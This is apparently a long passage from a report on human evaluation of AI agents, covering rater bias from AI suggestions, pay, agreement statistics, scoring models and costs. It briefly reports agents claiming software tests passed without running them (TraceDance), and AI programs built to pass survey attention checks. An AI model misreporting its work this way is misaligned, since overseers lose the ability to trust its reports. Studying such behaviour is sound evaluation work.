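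Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing the checks in one survey is much easier than going undetected on a well-run platform, where the program would also need a believable account history and have to pass checks on devices and on behaviour across many surveys. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the question, but their distinction is sound. Westwood showed that such a program can work, but not how many are in use.

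A study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey providers as AI-generated, but around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). In an earlier test, Prolific's detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood points out that outside researchers cannot check this because Prolific has not given them access to the detector.

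The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts. Three current chatbots given the survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Ordinary attention checks can therefore catch the crude bots that seem to be common now, but may miss the more capable ones that could replace them.

Xu and Malkin tried browser agents from several companies and found that the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people. It is therefore worth stating on the form that only humans may answer and asking directly whether the respondent is an AI, though this will not stop someone who has built a program to lie.

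### Seeing an AI's answer first

Raters can also lose their independence because of what the evaluator shows them. Tallam's article mentions an experiment in which automated suggestions changed how crowdworkers labelled text. Her description matches the study by Schroeder and colleagues, who collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 people.

In the main part of the experiment, crowdworkers labelled 200 quotations from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, choosing from 20 labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people judged each quotation, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided. The other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

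The majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when workers saw no suggestions and by 81–87%, depending on the format, when they did. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the shift. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident but did not work faster, although some of the extra time may have gone on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They were about as likely to fail the reference items as the unaided group, so those checks would not have revealed the shift.

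Showing workers GPT-4's suggestions changed what the labels appeared to show. Unaided workers found four quotations in which people had based a vaccine decision on data, while workers who saw the plain list of suggestions found 19. The suggestions also made GPT-4 appear much more accurate. Its F1 score was 0.47 when measured against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. F1 combines the share of GPT-4's labels that were correct with the share of correct labels it found, and a perfect score is 1.

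Suggestions are less of a problem when they are usually right and raters are willing to correct them. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), annotators accepted between 68% and 73% of suggested labels, and the share did not grow over time. Their labels were more accurate and more consistent than those of annotators who saw no suggestions. But the researchers could tell that the suggestions improved accuracy only because they had expert labels for comparison. When human ratings are themselves the standard, as they often are for agents, nobody can tell whether a suggestion corrected a rater or misled them.

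An evaluator who wants to know whether an automatic judge agrees with people should hide the judge's verdict and earlier raters' scores from each rater until that rater has scored the attempt. If raters need help with a long trajectory, the evaluator can have some of them work without help and compare the two groups' ratings.

### Pay and time

The way raters are paid affects how carefully they work. BASALT paid $3.75 per comparison, expecting each to take 15 minutes, for a rate of $15 an hour. Workers took 5.12 minutes on average, so they earned about $44 an hour. A flat fee gives workers a reason to rush, since someone who finished in two minutes would have made over $110 an hour.

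Workers spent an average of 6.3 minutes comparing two attempts at building a house, including filling in the form. Human players needed about six and a half minutes to build one, so two videos of that length would take 13 minutes to watch at normal speed. We can't conclude from the times alone that workers were careless, because many of the agents' videos may have been shorter and raters can safely skip aimless walking. Still, evaluators should compare the time raters spend with the length of the videos they are supposed to watch, and set the fee after a trial run.

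Paying raters by the hour removes the financial incentive to rush, but a quota can still pressure them to. Even a conscientious contractor who has ten minutes to judge a forty-minute recording has to skip most of it, and may miss the agent deleting the wrong file.

Evidence on task length is mixed. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI assistance in longer submissions and in better-paid ones. Better-paid studies may ask harder questions, so this does not show that higher pay makes people careless. Xu and Malkin found no significant difference between a five-minute survey and a ten-minute one, but with only 50 people in each group they could have missed a moderate effect.

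Researchers rarely refuse to pay for bad work, though doing so might deter it. Among AI-assisted submissions to studies that explicitly banned AI, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 for which researchers had decided whether to pay. The researchers had paid for all 60. Strict rejection can also distort ratings. When evaluators demand a 99% acceptance rate, two rejections in 150 jobs are enough to shut a worker out. Workers facing that risk may give the answer they think the client expects, even if they saw something different. Xu and Malkin kept payment separate from the decision to exclude data by promising to pay everyone, whether or not they suspected AI use. Evaluators can do the same and leave doubtful ratings out of the results.

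## Measuring how far raters agree, and whether they are right

The simplest measure of agreement between raters is raw agreement, the share of attempts to which two raters give the same verdict. It can make raters look more consistent than they are, because two people who guessed without watching the recordings would still agree on some attempts by chance.

### Correcting for chance

How often raters agree by chance depends on how common each verdict is. Two raters who each toss a fair coin will agree half the time. If each instead marks a random 90% of attempts as failures, they will agree on 82% of attempts, with both saying "fail" on 81% and "pass" on 1%.

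Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the raters' improvement on chance with the largest improvement possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often. For pass-or-fail verdicts, chance agreement is the product of the two raters' pass rates plus the product of their failure rates.

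*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built tests from recordings of agents that had behaved badly in real use, for instance by claiming that software tests had passed without running them. In each test, a language model receives the recording up to just before the mistake and produces the next step. Two annotators scored each of 84 such steps from 0 to 5 against a written rubric, with 4 or more counting as a pass. They agreed on whether the step passed in 81.0% of cases.

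The raw agreement of about 80.9% overstates how reliable the annotators were, because they passed only 16.7% of the steps. At that rate, they would have agreed by chance 0.167 × 0.167 + 0.833 × 0.833, or about 72.2%, of the time. Their actual agreement was 8.7 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 27.8, which gives a kappa of 0.31. Someone who marked every step as a fail without reading it would have agreed with an annotator 83.3% of the time, more often than the annotators agreed with each other.

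The published percentages imply that both annotators passed 6 steps, both failed 62, and they split on 16. They usually agreed that a step was bad, but when one annotator passed a step, the other did so only 43% of the time. The pass rate is therefore 7% if both annotators have to approve a step and 26% if one approval is enough.

Raw agreement of 81% can also go with a much higher kappa. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), trained coders answered yes-or-no questions about research papers and matched the lead authors' answers 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. These figures imply chance agreement of about 61%, so the answers must have been more evenly split than in *TraceDance*. On multiple-choice questions, the coders matched only 69% of the time but had a kappa of 0.52, because matching by luck is less likely when there are more options.

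Kappa can be low even when raters agree on almost every item, if one verdict is very rare. Suppose two careful raters watch 100 attempts by a weak agent. Each passes two attempts, but they have only one of those passes in common. They agree on 98 attempts, yet their kappa is 0.49. Evaluators should therefore publish the counts as well as the kappa, and readers should be wary of comparing kappas when pass rates differ widely. Small samples also make kappa imprecise. The *TraceDance* figure is based on 84 items, and the usual approximation gives it a 95% range of roughly 0 to 0.6.

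### Larger groups and numeric scores

Cohen's kappa suits two raters who judge the same items by choosing between categories. Ratings from a crowd rarely look like this, since dozens of people may each judge a different handful of attempts. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and does not need everyone to judge everything. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, use it to compare people who label political texts, and define it in terms of disagreement:

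alpha = 1 − (disagreement observed within items ÷ disagreement expected from the overall mix of answers)

Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. If the ratings are scores, an evaluator can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. This would matter in *TraceDance*, where the two annotators gave the same score to only 46% of the steps but came within one point on 73%.

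Another option for numeric scores is the intraclass correlation coefficient, which Li and colleagues used to compare rating scales. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the attempts, rather than from differences between raters or from noise. Suppose one rater gives three attempts scores of 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. An ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, but the intraclass correlation for exact agreement is 0.67 because the second rater always scores one point higher. Another version of the coefficient ignores constant gaps between raters and gives 1. That version is enough if the evaluator only wants to rank attempts that the same people have all scored, but the exact-agreement version is the right choice if attempts have to reach a pass mark.

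Readers also need to know whether a coefficient describes one rater or the average of several. In Li and colleagues' experiment, scores averaged across twelve student raters had a reliability of about 0.95. By the standard formula, the reliability of a single student's scores would have been only about 0.6.

### How far people agree about agents

Recent studies have asked people different questions about agents. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, graduate students judged whether a phone agent had completed its task. In *LPS-BENCH*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had annotators check whether agents stayed safe throughout long tasks with simulated tools. They describe, for example, the danger of an agent deleting important files when asked to "clean up my workspace".

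*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) asked software engineers and computer science researchers to compare pairs of customer-service conversations and choose the better one on a single quality: friendliness, clarity, or how well the agent resolved the customer's problem. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) had data scientists assess an automatic judge's criticisms of an agent, so their ratings concern the agent's work only indirectly.

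The table includes only agreement between people.

| Study | Raters | What they judged | Items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 2 annotators | Whether the agent was safe, unsafe or failed to run | 216 attempts | 97.2% |
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | 9 graduate students, 2–4 per attempt | Whether a phone agent succeeded | 931 attempts | 88.4%, average over pairs of raters |
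| Min and colleagues | 8 annotators, 2 per step | Whether an agent's next step was acceptable | 84 steps | 81.0%; kappa 0.31 |
| Chang and colleagues | 6 engineers and researchers, 3 per pair | Which of two conversations was better on one quality | 150 pairs | 67.6%, average over pairs of raters; alpha 0.35 |
| Pisupati and colleagues | 3 data scientists | Whether an automatic judge's criticism was sound | Criticisms of 15 attempts | Alpha about 0.78 |

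After correcting for chance, the *PADMÉ* raters agreed about as well as the *TraceDance* annotators, although their raw percentage agreement was much lower. Raters choosing between two conversations would agree by chance about half the time, but chance agreement was higher in *TraceDance* because passes were rare. The phone-agent study does not give a kappa, but 53% of its attempts were successes, so its 88.4% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.77.

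The tasks also explain some of the differences. Each case in *LPS-BENCH* had its own written criterion for safe behaviour, which probably helped the annotators reach 97%. The *PADMÉ* raters had to choose a side even when two conversations seemed equally good, so some of their disagreement may be random. All three raters made the same choice on 51% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

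Agreement can also depend heavily on which raters an evaluator recruits. Chang and colleagues divided their six raters into two panels that each judged 75 pairs under the same guidelines. One panel had an alpha of 0.45 and the other 0.24. Agreement between any two raters ranged from 56% to 81% of pairs. A study with only two raters cannot measure this variation.

The data scientists in *Counsel* agreed about whether criticisms of the agent were sound (alpha = 0.78). Each had more than ten years' experience, and they practised and discussed examples beforehand. They also all saw the same criticism before giving their verdict, and earlier experiments found that suggestions like this can make raters' judgments more similar. They might have agreed less if they had had to find the agent's errors themselves.

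None of these panels resembles a crowd. The largest had nine people, and those whose backgrounds are clear were graduate students, technical staff and interns at the researchers' own company, or experienced professionals. An evaluator who recruits hundreds of strangers should probably expect less agreement than the table shows. A study of political texts by Nakamura and colleagues provides some evidence for this. It used 165 crowdworkers and three trained coders, who were the researchers themselves, and the crowdworkers agreed with the trained coders substantially less than recent language models did. Watching an agent is a different task, so the gap may not be the same size.

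Readers often cannot make comparisons like these because researchers leave out the figures. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, all of which used people to evaluate long computer-generated texts. They checked each paper for 20 details about the evaluation, giving credit for even a brief mention. Only around half of the papers included the raters' guidelines or justified the choice of qualities to rate. Spurthi Tallam's article in the Hindustan Times, which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half of the papers did not say whether raters agreed, and fewer than a third explained how the researchers resolved disagreements.

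An agreement figure is worth publishing even when raters settle their disputes by discussion, because it shows how often they agreed beforehand. The graduate students in the phone-agent study agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing every disputed attempt. Mei and colleagues, however, accept that the figure may be unnecessary when raters settle disputes this way.

How much agreement is enough depends on how the ratings will be used. Even people looking up facts in a document disagree fairly often. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), another survey of how researchers report human annotation, coders gave identical answers 79.2% of the time. Their alpha was 0.585, which the paper calls decent. An alpha of this size may be acceptable when an evaluator averages many ratings to compare two agents, but it would be worrying if one person's verdict decided whether an agent could be trusted with a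 hospital's records.

### Comparing people with an automatic judge

Researchers often compare an automatic judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. The two figures often measure different things, so similar values do not necessarily show that the judge can replace a person.

In *TraceDance*, a panel of three language models also agreed with the human annotators 81.0% of the time, and its kappa was higher, at 0.40. Min and colleagues conclude that the panel agrees with people at least as well as people agree with each other. This is a low standard, given how rarely the annotators agreed on a pass. The panel was also more lenient, giving an average score of 2.46 compared with the annotators' 1.68, and its published results imply that it passed about 23% of the steps. An evaluator who replaced the annotators with this panel would report a higher pass rate for the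 same behaviour, even though raw agreement would look unchanged.

In the phone-agent study, the best automatic judge in the main comparison matched the human labels 90.9% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 88.4% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the judge was compared with labels that the students had already discussed and corrected, whereas the students' figure compares one person's first answer with another's. If two people are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on only 82% of attempts. A judge that is also right 90% of the time will match a perfect set of labels on 90% of attempts, so it will appear more accurate than the two people even though it is equally accurate.

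Leaving out disputed attempts can also make an automatic judge look more accurate than it is. The judge in *LPS-BENCH* matched 202 of the 210 verdicts on which both annotators agreed, or 96.2%. Chen and colleagues excluded the other six attempts, but counting all six as errors would only lower the figure to 93.5%. The same practice would be much more misleading in *PADMÉ*, where it would remove nearly half of the pairs.

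### Why raters disagree

Careless mistakes, unclear instructions and real disagreement about what counts as good all lower an agreement coefficient in the same way, but each needs a different remedy.

A slip is a mistake the rater would admit after watching the recording again, such as missing the moment an agent deleted a file. More training, more time or another rater can help.

Unclear instructions can lead two careful people to apply different rules. When annotators in *TraceDance* reported problems with the rubrics, their most common complaint by far (21 mentions) was that the boundaries between neighbouring scores were unclear. A designer could add examples of steps that deserve a 3 and steps that deserve a 4, since that boundary decides whether a step passes.

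Nakamura and colleagues found that clarifying a vague set of instructions for labelling political texts increased agreement between people, and between people and language models. In their main experiment, which repeated labelling tasks from 14 published studies, crowdworkers and models disagreed more about the texts that had also divided the trained coders. They interpret this as a sign that the texts or the instructions were ambiguous. That is plausible, but when people rate agents, disagreement may also arise because many raters miss the same brief event in a fast recording. An evaluator can use clusters of disagreement to find attempts worth examining, but cannot always infer from them what went wrong.

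Raters still differ in judgement even when they have seen the same things and understood the same instructions. *PADMÉ* defined a friendly agent as one that acknowledged the customer's situation and delivered bad news with care. One rater might think an agent that apologises in every message fits this description well, while another finds the apologies tiresome.

Asking raters how sure they are helps to identify difficult cases. Alpha in *PADMÉ* was 0.55 for the 41 pairs on which all three raters said they were certain, and 0.27 for the rest. An alpha of 0.55 still means plenty of disagreement, though, and low confidence could come from any of the three causes.

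A more informative check is to have two raters review together a sample of the attempts they disagree on, after both have submitted their ratings. If one points out an event the other missed and the other changes their verdict, the disagreement was due to an oversight. If they find that they read a rule differently, the evaluator needs to rewrite the rule and, as Tallam recommends, recheck earlier batches. If they agree on what happened and what the rule means but still reach different verdicts, they probably have different standards.

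### Whether to settle on one answer

Evaluators usually turn several ratings into one label by majority vote. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) argue in *STABLEVAL* that this throws away useful information. A vote of three to two produces the same label as five to nothing, although one rater could have reversed the closer result. If enough labels depend on a single vote, replacing a few raters can change how closely matched agents rank.

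Their method uses the pattern of all the ratings to estimate how often each rater makes each kind of error. It then gives an attempt partial credit according to how likely it is to be good. Suppose two lenient raters approve 90% of good attempts but also 60% of bad ones, while a stricter rater approves 90% of good attempts and only 10% of bad ones. The lenient raters approve an attempt and the strict one rejects it. If half of all attempts are good and the raters err independently, the probability that this one is good is:

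(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.20

A majority vote would count the attempt as a full success, while this method gives it a fifth of the credit. Bonagiri and colleagues report that their method produced more stable rankings than majority voting on four sets of human ratings. The ratings covered chatbot answers, abusive conversations and two kinds of summary, but no agents carrying out long tasks.

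The method assumes that every attempt has a correct quality level that raters observe imperfectly, so it handles careless errors and uneven strictness better than differences in taste. If a third of customers prefer brief replies and the rest prefer chatty ones, it may treat the first group as poor raters. An evaluator who wants to respect both preferences can report the split or give separate results for each group.

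There are also good reasons to insist on one answer. A company has to decide whether to release an agent, and the agent needs a rule on whether it may issue a refund. In Tallam's example, raters disagree about whether a customer-service chatbot should offer a refund immediately or try to fix the problem first. She argues that the institution should decide, because this is a question of policy that a majority of outside contractors has no authority to settle. Raters can then apply the institution's rule whatever their own preference.

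Raters can also reach one answer by discussing disputed attempts, as the students in the phone-agent study did. Discussion can correct slips, but a confident rater may also talk a colleague out of a correct judgement, so evaluators should keep the original ratings.

A rule that makes agreement easy can also make the ratings less meaningful. Nakamura and colleagues give the example of classifying texts by counting a keyword, which anyone can repeat exactly but which may miss the concept the researcher cares about. Raters told to call an agent friendly whenever it wrote "thank you" would agree almost perfectly, but they would also call a rude agent friendly if it had learned to use the phrase.

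Expecting a single correct answer makes most sense when somebody has the authority to set the standard, as with safety rules and company policy. When raters stand in for users to show what those users like, their disagreement should be reported as part of the result.

### Whether the raters are right

When there is a correct verdict, agreement sets an upper limit on raters' average accuracy. If two people disagree about whether an agent succeeded, one of them must be wrong. The students in the phone-agent study disagreed 11.6% of the time, so their average accuracy before discussion cannot have been much above 94%. Raters can also make the same mistake, so high agreement does not guarantee high accuracy. To find out how often raters share a mistake, an evaluator needs evidence that does not depend on their opinions.

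In a trial published in 2025, METR, an AI evaluation organisation, timed software developers on tasks and randomly determined whether they could use AI tools on each one. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note that the tools increased the time developers took, despite expectations that they would help. The trial tested the tools of its time, so it does not show whether current agents save time. But it shows why a survey asking whether an agent saves time is a poor substitute for timing the work. If everyone expects a tool to help, they may all report that it did.

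An independent standard for qualities such as friendliness can be hard to find. Chang and colleagues created pairs of conversations by instructing an agent to perform better in one than in the other. In 73% of pairs, the majority of the panel preferred the conversation that was meant to be better. The raters weren't necessarily wrong about the other 27%, because the agent may not have followed its instructions. The researchers used the raters' choices to check the intended order. After they used two automatic judges to filter out doubtful pairs, the majority's choice matched the intended order in 85% of the remaining pairs.

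When a task has a definite outcome, evaluators can test raters more clearly by comparing their ratings with confirmed results on reference items. DeepMind checked its raters this way and found a balanced accuracy close to 90%, which is better evidence that they were right than any agreement figure in the table.

Evaluators should also report raters' errors on successful and failed attempts separately. The false approval rate is the share of failed attempts that raters mark as successful. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, and raters correctly judge 90% of the successes and 90% of the failures. They will approve 18 successes and 8 failures, and report a success rate of 26% instead of 20%. Nearly a third of the attempts they approve will be failures, although the false approval rate is only 10%. With equally accurate raters, this share would be larger for a weaker agent.

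These error rates apply only to attempts like the ones in the test. Raters may be less accurate on longer recordings or subtler failures, and training an agent to win their approval can also reduce their accuracy. An evaluator who changes the agent therefore needs new reference items that include the new agent's failures.

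## How many ratings are needed and what they cost

A single rating is weak evidence about an agent, because the agent may have been lucky and the rater may have been careless. Evaluators therefore combine many ratings into a score. The number they need depends on how small a difference they want to detect and how often raters make the same mistakes. The price of each rating depends mostly on how long one attempt takes to judge.

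### Turning choices into scores

With pass-or-fail ratings, the score can be the share of attempts that passed. Pairwise comparisons are harder to score, because an agent that won 70% of its comparisons may have faced only weak opponents.

The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, corrects for this by giving each agent a positive number for its strength. The chance that a rater prefers agent A to agent B is:

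strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

An agent with a strength of 3 should beat an agent with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons. A program searches for the strengths that make the raters' actual choices most likely.

The model can also predict results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 75% of the time, its odds are 3 to 1. If B beats C 60% of the time, its odds are 1.5 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 4.5 to 1, so A should beat C about 82% of the time.

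BASALT needed this kind of pooling. Its ranking covered 13 teams' agents, two simple agents and two human experts, which make 136 possible pairs on each of four tasks. Spread evenly, the 3,049 comparisons would give each pair fewer than six per task. Six choices reveal little about which of two players is better, but their comparisons with the other 15 players help to rank them.

Bradley–Terry describes each agent with a single number, so its ranking cannot show circular preferences. Raters might prefer A to B because it is faster, B to C because it is tidier, and C to A because it follows instructions more closely. The model would give all three similar strengths. An evaluator can look for such cases by comparing predicted and actual win rates for the pairs that raters judged most often.

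Milani and colleagues used TrueSkill, a system Microsoft researchers designed to rate players of online games. TrueSkill describes each agent's skill with a mean and an uncertainty (a standard deviation). By convention, a new agent starts with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.3. If it beats another new agent, its mean rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and both uncertainties shrink to 7.2.

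If a new agent beats an established one with a mean of 30 and an uncertainty of 1, the new agent's mean rises by 7.7 points. The established agent's mean falls by only 0.1, because one surprising result is little evidence against a long record. Elo, the older system from chess, normally changes both players' ratings by the same amount and doesn't track uncertainty.

Milani and colleagues prefer TrueSkill to Elo partly for this reason, but their comparison leaves out Bradley–Terry, which would suit a finished competition at least as well as TrueSkill. The agents no longer change, the order of the ratings doesn't affect the Bradley–Terry result, and the evaluator can measure uncertainty by refitting the model to random resamples of the comparisons.

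Distances between scores are easy to over-interpret. In the competition's retrospective, the winning agent, GoUp, scored 0.73 below the weaker of the two human experts. In the dataset that Milani and colleagues published later, the gap is 1.44. GoUp and the two experts rank in the same order in both sources, so a reader can rely on the order more than on the size of the gap.

These models treat every rater's choice as equally informative. Estimating each rater's error rates from the ratings alone, as STABLEVAL does, goes back to a method that Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. For pass-or-fail ratings it works like this:

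1. Take the majority verdict on each attempt as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate how often each rater passes attempts that seem bad and fails attempts that seem good.
3. Recalculate how likely each attempt is to be good, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

If a rater is equally accurate on good and bad attempts, their vote has a weight equal to the natural logarithm of their odds of being right. The weight is 2.2 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.85 for one who is right 70% of the time, so the better rater outvotes two of the weaker ones but not three.

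The method can go badly wrong because it can only check ratings against other ratings. Suppose four raters out of five regularly fail to notice when an agent deletes a file, and the fifth always notices. The program's first guess matches the four raters' ratings, so the fifth rater appears to reject good attempts and the program gives her less weight.

### What averaging cannot fix

If five raters each misjudge 30% of attempts and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on only 16% of attempts, because at least three raters must err on the same one. With 15 such raters, the majority is wrong on 5%.

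If all five raters misjudge exactly the same attempts because they share a misperception, the majority is still wrong 30% of the time, and adding ten more raters who share it doesn't lower that rate.

Real panels probably fall in between. Suppose one attempt in ten fools every rater, and raters err independently on 22% of the rest, so that each rater is still wrong 30% of the time. A majority of five is then wrong on 17% of attempts, which is hardly worse than with fully independent raters, so a small panel would not reveal the shared errors. But a majority of 15 is still wrong on 11%, and no panel, however large, gets below 10%.

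An evaluator in this position should spend the money on giving raters better evidence. If raters cannot see from the video that a file is missing, a list of files before and after the attempt will help more than another hundred raters.

### How many comparisons are enough

Random error is easier to plan for. If comparisons are independent, an evaluator who wants to know a win rate to within a given margin, with 95% confidence, needs:

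number of comparisons = 1.96² × win rate × (1 − win rate) ÷ margin²

The number of ratings needed is largest when the win rate is 50%, so that is the safest assumption before the study starts. At that win rate, a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires 385 ratings, and halving the margin quadruples the number.

Detecting a 5-point advantage takes more comparisons than measuring a win rate to within 5 points. If raters truly prefer the new version of an agent 55% of the time, a study with 385 comparisons has only about an even chance of showing that it is better. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 780 comparisons. If raters prefer the new version 60% of the time, about 195 comparisons are enough for the same 80% chance.

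Draws also increase the number of comparisons needed. At the 2022 BASALT competition's draw rates of 28% to 44%, an evaluator would have to pay for about 535 to 690 comparisons to get 385 in which the rater picks a winner.

The formula also assumes that each comparison brings fresh information, which is doubtful when one person makes hundreds of them. A rater who likes fast-moving agents will favour them every time. Statisticians describe this with the within-rater correlation, which is 0 if two answers from the same person are no more alike than answers from two strangers. The number of independent ratings that a set is worth is then roughly:

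total ratings ÷ (1 + (ratings per person − 1) × correlation)

BASALT's 65 workers contributed about 47 comparisons each. If the correlation between comparisons by the same worker is assumed to be 0.05, the 3,049 comparisons carry about as much information as 925 independent ones. That number would be about 2,090 with a correlation of 0.01 and about 545 with 0.10. The true correlation has to be estimated from the data, but even a small one matters when each worker makes many comparisons.

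Uneven workloads make the loss worse. With the same correlation of 0.05, accounting for BASALT's few very busy workers would make its comparisons equivalent to roughly 600 independent comparisons at best. Having 100 people do ten comparisons each is usually better than having 20 people do 50 each, as long as training the larger group does not cost too much.

### More attempts or more raters

The same problem arises when many people watch the same few recordings. Milani and colleagues specify 11 test worlds for each Minecraft task. If an agent made one attempt in each, a thousand raters could establish very precisely how good those 11 attempts were, but not how the agent would do in a twelfth world. Even with perfect judgements, a success rate based on 11 attempts can be off by about 30 percentage points either way.

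Current agent benchmarks have more tasks but still face this limit. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 133 tasks in a simulated iPhone that holds a fictional user's messages, bank records and travel plans. The best agent completed 52% of them. Resampling the tasks gave an estimated margin of error of 8.3 percentage points either way, and 14.8 points for the 27 tasks that involve a single app. This uncertainty comes from the number of tasks, so more raters per task would not reduce it.

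Google researchers Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, describe a simulator for studying the choice between more items and more raters. It repeatedly compares two models of known, different quality, using 100 to 50,000 items and 1 to 500 raters per item, and checks how reliably each combination detects the difference.

The best split between items and raters per item depended on what the evaluator wanted to measure. Adding items generally helped more for measuring how often a model matched the majority's verdict, while adding raters per item worked better for capturing the full range of opinion. Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that evaluators often need more than ten. A total of about 1,000 ratings could be enough with a good split, while a bad split could give unreliable results even with more ratings.

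The simulations used ratings of toxic social media comments, the safety of chatbot conversations, offensive text and tweets about jobs, but no data on agents. Ten opinions on whether a comment is offensive are informative because people disagree for reasons that matter in themselves, but ten opinions on whether an agent booked the right flight would mostly repeat each other.

The costs differ as well. Existing comments are nearly free to collect and take seconds to read, while an agent's attempt takes computing time to produce and may take half an hour to judge. When the aim is an average score, a standard result from survey sampling gives the best number of raters per attempt:

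√((cost of an attempt ÷ cost of a rating) × (variation between raters ÷ variation between attempts))

Suppose an attempt costs $20 to run and $5 to rate, and raters' scores for the same attempt vary as much as quality varies between attempts. Then two raters per attempt is best. If the attempt costs $1 to run, the formula gives less than one, so each attempt should have a single rater. The evaluator should still have a second person rate some attempts to measure how much raters agree.

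### The price of a rating

BASALT is one of the few evaluations of agents with a published bill. Milani and colleagues spent $14,849.16 on collecting their ratings, or about $4.87 for each of the 3,049 comparisons they kept. At that price, the margins of error discussed above would cost:

| Margin of error | Independent comparisons | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 | $470 |
| 5 points | 385 | $1,875 |
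| 3 points | 1,068 | $5,200 |
| 2 points | 2,401 | $11,700 |
| 1 point | 9,604 | $46,800 |

These prices cover one pair of agents on one task. Comparing that pair with 5-point precision on each of the four Minecraft tasks would cost $7,500. The figures also assume that ratings are independent, so if a few raters supply most of them, the real cost could be several times higher.

Workers received $3.75 of the $4.87. The remaining $1.12 included bonuses for workers who helped debug the form, and probably platform fees and payment for some of the answers that the organisers later discarded. The total excludes the time the organisers spent writing the quiz, building the website and reading the explanations.

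The organisers also paid a higher hourly rate than they intended, because each comparison took about a third of the time they had planned for. At the intended rate, the fee would have been $1.28 per comparison, and the fees for all 3,049 comparisons would have been about $3,900 instead of about $11,400.

Reusing old ratings saves more money than reducing the fee. Milani and colleagues published their recordings and comparisons so that other researchers could add an agent to the ranking. Researchers who do this pay only for comparisons that include the new agent.

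### Why longer tasks cost more

BASALT's raters watched short videos of a popular game, but judging a current agent often means reading a long technical record, which fewer people can do.

The data scientists in *Counsel* spent about 20 minutes on each customer-service attempt and 30 minutes on each data-science attempt. This was easier than rating from scratch, because they checked only errors that an automatic judge had flagged, and nobody looked for errors the judge had missed. For SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, Pisupati and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people needed about two hours to annotate one attempt. An experienced engineer would take about one hour to do the task itself.

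Sun and colleagues spent roughly 800 hours labelling 1,019 attempts by agents that operate computers and phones, about 47 minutes per attempt. That time covered three independent annotators per attempt, two senior reviewers when the annotators disagreed, and a further check of the hardest cases.

*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that write an evaluation plan and scoring code for a given agent. Three engineers compared pairs of these plans and their code. Each engineer spent 68 minutes per case on average, so 40 cases took about 136 hours of engineers' time.

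| Study | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Milani and colleagues | One rater comparing two Minecraft videos | 5 minutes |
| Pisupati and colleagues | One rater checking flagged errors in one customer-service attempt | 20 minutes |
| Pisupati and colleagues | One rater checking flagged errors in one data-science attempt | 30 minutes |
| Sun and colleagues | All raters and reviewers labelling one computer or phone attempt | 47 minutes |
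| Zhou and colleagues | One rater comparing two evaluation plans and their code | 68 minutes |

If each of the 385 comparisons requires a professional to spend 30 minutes on each of two attempts, the work takes 385 hours. At an assumed $50 an hour, it costs $19,250, about ten times the price of 385 BASALT comparisons. At two hours per attempt, the cost rises to $77,000.

Longer attempts take more time to rate, partly because there is more to read and partly because each step takes more effort. If a user asks at the start for a hotel under $200, the rater has to remember that limit when the agent pays at step 60. An agent may also do something that looks wrong and correct it 20 steps later, so the rater cannot safely stop at the first apparent mistake.

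Long tasks are also more likely to need specialists, who charge more, and raters are more likely to disagree about them, which means paying for a second or third opinion. Sun and colleagues found that failed attempts were much longer than successful ones, so a weak agent can cost more to evaluate than a strong one.

The tasks keep getting longer. Pisupati and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every seven months. METR's January 2026 update put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Rating time may not grow as fast, because some long tasks have results that are quick to check, but human wages will not fall to offset the extra time.

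### What automatic judges save

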